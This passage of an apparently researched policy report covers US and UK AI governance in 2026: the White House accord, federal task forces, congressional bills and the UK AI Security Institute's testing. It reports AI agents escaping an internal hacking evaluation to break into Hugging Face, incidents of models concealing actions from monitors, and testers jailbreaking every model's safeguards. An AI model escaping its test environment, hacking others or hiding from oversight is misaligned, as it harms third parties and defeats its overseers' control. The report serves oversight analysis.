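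Each company promised four layers of control and audit, including strong internal controls over what its models can do and how well they keep to their intended goals. The companies also agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether the systems behave as intended. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes a promise to prevent AI tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". This promise addresses the problem behind the Hugging Face breach more directly than the June order does, because it covers a model's own conduct as well as its usefulness to an attacker.

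The companies made these promises while President Trump was dismissing the danger. He had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and attributed concerns about loss of control to "negative forces", so his signature did not mean that he had accepted the critics' view of the risk.

The accord is voluntary, so its value depends on what the companies do next. On December 3 administration officials met representatives of all six to set dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, gives the White House's account of the results:

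- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls against models entering systems unexpectedly.
- By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for these controls are to be in place.
- By the same date, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

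These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. Judging the auditor's quality is much harder, since the company does the hiring and the White House's summary mentions no duty to publish an audit and no penalty for a bad one.

### "Super intelligence" as an official term

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in their letters, reports and policy documents. The instruction applies as far as the law allows and does not cover terms in statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

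Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human ability. The federal term "super intelligence" (SI) is much broader. It refers to AI as existing federal statutes define it, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), which cites an explanation by the Food and Drug Administration. An ordinary customer-service chatbot can therefore count as SI, so readers cannot tell from the name of a federal "super intelligence" body whether it concentrates on the most powerful systems.

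### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 in a post on his social network, Truth Social. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the post, which names four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who heads the Force;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
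- Emil Michael, the War Department's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to the names in the post. The lists may be compatible, because the post names the Force's leaders and the article also covers others it will include. Neither list includes anyone from CAISI. Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had become director of national intelligence only on August 3.

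The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its first purpose, in Trump's words, is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It must also protect the interests of Americans and coordinate the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

The Force's main task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, with recommendations on the federal government's role in overseeing it. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and other failures, and how the government could respond better, including with its existing powers. This review is directly relevant to the events of the summer, when companies decided for themselves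 what to disclose and when.

Before their report was due, members of the administration's AI task force took part in the December 3 meeting with the accord's signatories, according to The Standard. They also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secret. The White House said afterward that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", but its statement included no evidence that outsiders could use to judge that claim.

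### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has something that the Force lacks, the power to prosecute. Section 4 of the June order had already told the attorney general to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers. On October 13 Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a memorandum creating a Super Intelligence Task Force within the department, which he announced on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* sets out its six tasks:

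1. Organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.
2. Keep investigations and cases in different offices from interfering with one another.
3. Recommend enforcement priorities that protect public safety and prevent misuse.
4. Serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force and, where appropriate, with other agencies.
5. Take over the work of the department's earlier AI task force and coordinate the civil lawsuits that the department itself brings on the subject.
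6. Write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on proposals for laws or rules that promote innovation without burdensome regulation.

The fifth task probably affects the states. Then-Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the earlier task force on January 9, 2026, four weeks after Trump told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. If Bondi's task force was that group, the officials who coordinate prosecutions of AI crime have also taken over the federal effort against state AI regulation.

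Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the task force as Blanche's designees. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists representatives from the FBI, the Antitrust, Civil, Criminal, National Fraud Enforcement and National Security Divisions, the Office of the Solicitor General, and a committee that speaks for federal prosecutors around the country.

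When the Justice Department's task force on AI misuse asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI-related investigation and again before they seek charges or settle a case. They can skip the notice if delay would endanger the public or lose evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review found no requirement for the task force's approval, but they still expect the notice requirement to slow investigations somewhat and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

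The task force produced its first guidance within a month. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) published a memorandum on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programs when deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memorandum cites the White House accord on the need for rigorous internal controls. Under the memorandum, telling a model to obey the law is not enough by itself, and companies should be ready to explain how they track risks, how senior managers learn of incidents and what their systems have permission to do.

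The department also said that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance created no new legal obligations. Unplanned behavior by a model does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will ask whether people in the company willfully took part in misconduct or deliberately ignored it. They may give the company credit for a sound compliance program even if it failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem early and reported it.

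This approach gives companies a reason to watch their models and come forward, but it limits the use of criminal law. The guidance weighs against charges over the Hugging Face breach unless prosecutors could show that someone at OpenAI had willfully allowed it or ignored clear signs of it. Without such evidence, the breach would be a matter for civil lawsuits and safety rules, of which there were few at the federal level.

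### Independence, enforcement and the race with China

The Force reports to the president, and its leaders are members of his administration. Its first stated purpose is to preserve the American lead. Officials who concluded that developers should slow down would be recommending something Trump had already rejected. Companies choose whether to submit a model and whom to hire as an auditor. The Justice Department can act against a company's will, but usually only after the harm has occurred, and only if someone has broken an existing law. Smalley describes a growing backlash against this hands-off approach from the public and some Republican lawmakers. In polling reported by CBS News, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure the appropriate use of AI.

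Clayton considers falling behind the greater danger. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Townhall. He argued that losing the lead would add to the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that the leading country is better placed to deal with them. The lead appears narrow. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in some areas at a fraction of the price. DeepSeek and Alibaba followed with new systems within weeks. If Chinese developers can soon match whatever an American company holds back, restraint in the United States alone would gain only a little time.

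That is a serious argument against a long unilateral pause, but it is less convincing as a defense of the current reviews. Publishing the framework's rules or using an auditor the company did not choose would not delay any model. A mandatory review would take some time, but the administration itself chose 30 days and plainly did not think that would end American leadership. The summer's incidents also count against the idea that being first brings safety, because the models that broke into other companies' systems were American.

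The June order's clearinghouse and CISA's directives are the least controversial part of the program and the part that best fits Clayton's concern. Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to the NSA, so a hospital or bank depends on repaired software and good defenses against a hostile user of such a model. The clearinghouse and directives are meant to provide these.

In June the administration showed that it could compel a company to act when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models. But companies could not have predicted that decision from the order, and the public cannot easily tell whether officials used the power well. Published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain the government as well as developers, which may be why part of the industry was open to a permanent regulator. The Force could recommend one in its February report, along with a duty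 to report serious incidents. A president can arrange voluntary reviews by order, but a licensing system or a general reporting duty would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

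## The US Congress

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI made the best-known early call in Congress for licensing AI developers. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models, set safety standards for them and require independent audits. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models. Three and a half years later, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

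### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings would take too long to teach senators what they needed to know. With the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The first brought Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Bill Gates together with union leaders, researchers and civil rights advocates. The other eight covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security.

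Hawley and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren objected that the heads of the richest technology companies were privately advising the Senate on their own regulation. At the first forum, senators could not question the guests directly. Schumer replied that people spoke more candidly without cameras, and that committees would keep holding public hearings. The organizers also published written statements from participants. The complaint about secrecy was sound, because a prepared statement does not show how an executive answered a hard question. The complaint about industry dominance fits the first forum better than the later ones, where many participants were academics and campaigners.

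In their May 2024 roadmap, the four senators asked the Senate's existing committees to write the bills and to consider when developers should have to test a model before release. Their most concrete proposal was an annual goal of $32 billion for non-defense AI research, although WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* gives the figure as at least $32 billion over three years. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said in November 2026 that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything".

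### The House task force

In February 2024 the House created its own task force, with 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans chosen by Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* describes the task force's purpose as keeping the American lead in AI and considering "guardrails" against misuse.

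The House AI task force's December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 subject areas. It did not rank the risks by severity, but its choice of subjects shows its priorities. It had chapters on privacy, civil rights, work, copyright, energy and health care, but none on losing control of a frontier model. The task force advised Congress to ask first whether AI had created a new problem or only a new version of one that existing law covers, and then to regulate in small steps, mostly through the agencies that already oversee each industry. The members found little evidence for restricting open models, but they wanted the government to keep watching for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. They left preemption of state laws for further study.

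Regulating AI industry by industry was defensible in 2024, when most evidence of extreme risk came from forecasts. But it left a gap, because no existing agency was responsible for a general-purpose model that breaks into another company's computers by itself.

The task force ended with that Congress. Obernolte wanted a permanent successor, and Axios (2025) reported in February 2025 that he was pressing for a House select committee on AI. In December 2025, House Democrats formed their own Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office (2025) announced Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs, with Lofgren and Frank Pallone as members because of their committee posts.

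The new commission revived the argument over industry influence. *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence in government, objected to members with "close ties to Big Tech". Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* later cited campaign finance records showing that AI investors, executives and political groups had given the five unusually strong support. Jeffries said the commission existed to work out what was necessary and give Congress an "aggressive framework" to act on. The donations are a fair reason for suspicion, but they do not determine what the members will do. Lieu later wrote a bill that would let the government shut down a company's models.

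### Hearings and probes in 2026

Many lawmakers were already worried before the July breach. In April, soon after Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

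The strongest reaction came in September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning that the laboratories were building systems they would not be able to control. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals that week. Hawley notified Altman that his subcommittee on disaster management was investigating the breach, and Blumenthal wrote to Altman separately asking for information. Some Republicans were suspicious of the timing. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

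These probes could obtain information that the companies had not volunteered, such as the prompt OpenAI gave its agents. But Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate on January 3, 2027, so a Democrat will decide whether to continue the investigation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to pursue. Congress instead spent the first days of December on the sale of Nvidia chips to China, about which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified.

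In November, House members from both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus's members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and inform Congress. A caucus is an informal association that cannot issue subpoenas, so the members would depend on people's willingness to talk.

### Three bills

Three bipartisan bills would regulate the same companies in different ways. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day.

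| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; duties increase with the developer's revenue and AI spending | Systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million, from companies with at least $500 million in revenue from them |
| Main duties | Take part in federal testing | Publish safety plans and model reports, report incidents, undergo audits | Keep the ability to shut systems down, report incidents |
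| Enforcing body | Energy Department | Commerce Department, the attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Department of Homeland Security |
| Power to stop a model | Bars release by a developer that does not take part | Temporary orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Orders after a covered incident |
| State law | No preemption | Preempts new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No preemption |

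The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to having the government itself do the testing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) says that the Energy Department would evaluate the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". The department's laboratories have nuclear expertise and secure facilities. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department because the public could see its work and safety would not be buried "inside the national security apparatus".

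Rep. Lori Trahan's bill with Obernolte is the most detailed of the three. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from her office describes three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on it at release and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that plan. The third tier, which has the heaviest duties, begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

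The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require companies in that top tier to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether the plan itself is good enough. A new under secretary of commerce would license these organizations and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence. The verifier would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce.

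The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

This system is stronger than the White House accord, under which companies choose auditors that no agency licenses. One weakness is that the verifier must decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely each is. There is no accepted way to calculate the likelihood of loss of control, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would be free to hire the more lenient one.

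The most contentious part of the FRONTIER Act is its treatment of state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This provision is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would preserve general laws, protections for minors and rules for those who deploy or use AI. The summary of the July bill does not include the three-year limit on preemption that Roll Call describes. That limit was in the sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

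In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan defended the July version as "a single, clear national standard" for developers, but by November she was rewriting it. The new version would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could set stricter rules, which the July version did not allow. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

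A floor is better for safety than a uniform rule, since states could respond to a new danger while Congress was deadlocked. But many companies and Republicans hope to get a uniform rule in exchange for accepting regulation. Trahan's change makes the bill more attractive to Democrats who already favored strong rules, but less so to the Republicans whose votes it would need.

Other proposals are further from agreement. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, on a bill whose text was not public in September. Klobuchar said it would require developers to have government experts test their models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects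 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### The Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House, 2026), but they had not written the bill in response to it. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). That draft would probably not have covered the breach.

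The training threshold is the easiest to meet. A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. OpenAI has not published the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol or of the unreleased model that took part in the attack, but leading models of 2026 very likely exceed that figure. If a chip costs roughly $2.50 an hour and performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million pays for 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 operations, a little below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of reproducing an older model's training could fall below $100 million, and the model would then drop out of the definition even though it was no safer.

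The revenue threshold is less clear. A covered company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, which for a breach in July 2026 means 2025. OpenAI's total revenue that year was far higher. But if "such technology" means a single model, a model that went on sale in 2026 had earned nothing in 2025, and a model used only inside the company never earns anything directly. The bill makes sense only if the phrase covers all of a company's large models together, and the text should make that explicit.

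The bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to others, for example through a programming interface or a hosted service. OpenAI's unreleased model would not meet this condition if regulators looked at each model separately. They could instead argue that OpenAI qualifies because of its commercial models, and that its duties extend to every system it owns above the computing threshold. This reading has some support because the definition of covered technology does not itself require a public release.

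The bill's exclusion of testing is the most serious obstacle. Its list of covered incidents includes loss of control and a system that conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and the behavior of OpenAI's agents arguably fits both. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents began their attack during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability.

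The Department of Homeland Security could argue that the test effectively ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks and that "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, is a separate category. A court might accept either argument. On the most natural reading, the exclusion protects the developer, because the bill does not address tests in which agents escape. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt about the testing exclusion and the unreleased model.

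Like OpenAI's, the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed took place during evaluations. In an August interview posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), Lieu said the bill had to pass this year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies, but his exclusion might leave those incidents out.

There is good reason to exclude some of what happens in testing from mandatory reporting, since a company that had to report every dangerous behavior its testers provoked might test less. Congress could keep the exclusion for behavior inside the test environment and remove it once a system reaches computers whose owners have not agreed to take part.

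The bill would not have prevented the breach, even if it had applied, because OpenAI discovered its own part only after the attack had peaked. The company would then have had 15 days to report to the department, but it made its announcement the next day. The bill would have had more effect afterward, when the department could have subpoenaed documents and testimony. An emergency order would have obliged OpenAI to preserve the models and their activity records for inspectors. Defying such an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

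The FRONTIER Act fits this case better because it covers internal use and counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exemption for tests. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. For OpenAI, that period might have started in late May, when employees saw agents reaching the internet. Under the same rule, officials could also have learned of Google's breaches weeks before the company confirmed them. However, the reports would be confidential, and the bill does not define loss of control. Companies would dispute whether a model that finds an internet connection left open by mistake is out of control.

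### The November elections

None of the three bills had become law by the election. In September, Speaker Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The House then left for a six-week recess, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centers, so some respondents may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue models.

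The new Democratic majorities can investigate without Republican help. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that committee chairs control hearings, usually hold the subpoena power and decide which bills reach a vote. Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would mean 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats have, and 290 representatives, about 31 more than they have. A Democratic bill with no Republican support therefore has almost no chance before 2029 unless Trump agrees to sign it.

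That leaves an opening for narrower measures. Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, and Trump has spoken in favor of kill switches. Lieu also has more influence now. On November 18, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. He wants to pass his bill in the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress meets, but in late November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass by January 3, it will expire and he will have to introduce it again.

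### A committee for AI

Several lawmakers think Congress also needs a new committee on AI. A select committee handles one subject alongside the permanent committees, and a joint committee has members from both chambers. In early September, Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, discussed a House select committee with Jeffries. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a Senate version on September 9, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on September 24. After the election, Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement in the contest for Senate Democratic leader while urging both candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to create such a committee. Van Hollen supported a joint committee, as does the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* focuses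 mainly on AI systems that automate AI research.

In his letter, Luján makes the fullest case for a Senate select committee on AI. AI affects national security, biotechnology, energy, financial markets and employment, each of which has its own committee. Luján believes task forces and caucuses have helped lawmakers learn about AI but cannot replace an institution that develops expertise and conducts sustained oversight (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, MeriTalk). He wanted the new panel to "complement, not displace" the existing committees. According to the same article, his letter did not specify the panel's membership or jurisdiction.

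The dispute centers on those missing details. Lau and colleagues write that, according to a November Semafor report, some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying Jeffries against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. They do not name the leaders. In the Senate, WFTV found hesitation among the Democrats and allied senators about to take over committees. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to "see the specifics". Sanders, who is likely to chair the committee on health, education and labor, did not endorse the idea and said action mattered more than the method. Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chairman, said taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

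The opponents are partly self-interested, but their argument about speed is reasonable. A new committee must find members, hire staff and agree on rules, while the permanent committees already have drafts to work on. If the new committee cannot send bills to the full chamber, it adds a stage to the legislative process. The House created a select committee on China in 2023 without that power, and its recommendations had to go through other committees. If an AI committee had that power, the existing chairs would lose some of their own, and they have enough influence to stop the committee from being created.

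Supporters of a joint committee have a stronger argument about expertise. Investigating an incident like the July breach requires reading thousands of agent transcripts and knowing what to ask the engineers, and it would be wasteful for half a dozen committees to hire the same few specialists. A joint committee could investigate for both chambers while existing committees continued to draft bills. It would need subpoena power from the start, or it would depend on companies' goodwill, as the Insight Forums did.

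Schumer won re-election as Democratic leader on December 1 without saying where he stood. Jeffries, who is about to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. On December 4, AP reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a new Senate committee or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

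## The United Kingdom

Since 2023 the British government has employed specialists who can check what AI companies claim, which the US Congress has debated doing. By 2026 Britain had one of the world's strongest teams of model testers. But no British law requires developers to give them models, and the leading developers are foreign companies or, like London-based Google DeepMind, owned by one. The testers therefore work by agreement with developers, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful new model without showing it to them first.

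### From a task force to an institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Ministers based it on the country's Covid-19 vaccine task force, and wanted Britain to build and adopt foundation models as well as make them safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build superhuman AI, became chair in June. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and narrowed its job to finding out how dangerous the most capable models were.

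In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak turned the task force into a permanent AI Safety Institute. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* cites the summit and the institute as examples of the government's sharper focus on safety. Because Sunak created the institute without an act of Parliament, it could start work quickly, but it had no powers over companies and a later minister could easily change its brief.

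In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He told it to concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave aside freedom of speech and bias, including models that discriminate against job applicants. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Loss of control remained on the agenda. Kyle told a security conference in Munich that it would be a catastrophe if people could no longer oversee and control advanced AI, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. When the US government renamed its own institute four months later, the announcement did not mention the risk of losing control of American models.

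The institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. The staff came from universities, safety organizations and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. According to the column, the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. This is probably a multi-year settlement, since it would last between three and four years at £66 million a year. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an AP report.

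Ministers announced another £120 million for the institute just before the Budget of October 28, 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that they also promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

### How the institute gets access to a model

The institute receives models before their release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains. Its staff measure what a model can do, try to get around its safeguards, and help the developer fix any weaknesses they find before many people use the model. The developer decides which models to hand over and can release a model whatever the testers find. In September 2026 Parliament's human rights committee pointed out that British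 regulators have no power to test a model before release or to block the release of one that poses unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, software engineering, autonomy and safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarizes the results:

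- The testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works against a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.
- Models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from less than 10 percent two years earlier. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.
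- Some models outperformed PhD-level researchers in tests of biological and chemical knowledge.
- The testers saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions. No model spontaneously behaved in a harmful way.

The last of these findings applied to the models and test conditions of the time. Seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute presented its report as evidence for decision-makers and made no policy recommendations.

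The institute publishes detailed results for some models, but much of its work is not public. A Mint columnist writes that the institute's employees sign strict non-disclosure agreements and voice their worries about new systems in private. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a new round of testing in October 2026, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the models involved. Some of this secrecy is necessary. Test details could help attackers, and developers would not lend unreleased products to a body that leaked. One drawback is that outsiders cannot tell how often the institute has found a serious fault in a model that its developer released anyway.

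### Interruptions in access

Developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to have their models tested before release, but doubts about this voluntary access arose within months. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* cites 2024 Politico reports that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to examine some of the models in time.

The interruption of the institute's access in September 2026 was more serious because the institute was by then an established partner. On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved customers. It had given American testers access before the release but, for the first time with any of its models, had left out the British institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that according to Anthropic no organization outside the United States had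 access to the model.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had examined them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy did not always prevent early British access, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

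On October 12 Narayan said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him describing weeks of discussions with the US government and the developers, including at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But Narayan acknowledged that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not be sure any arrangement would last.

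### The evaluations of 2026

The institute's most closely watched tests concern hacking. Its 95 short tasks, at four levels of difficulty, test skills such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes the results for the model, which Anthropic announced on April 7. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged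 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the attack, in 2 of 10 attempts. It also had a 71.4 percent success rate on the expert-level short tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two competing companies had reached a similar level within weeks of each other, so Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos could give defenders only a short time to prepare.

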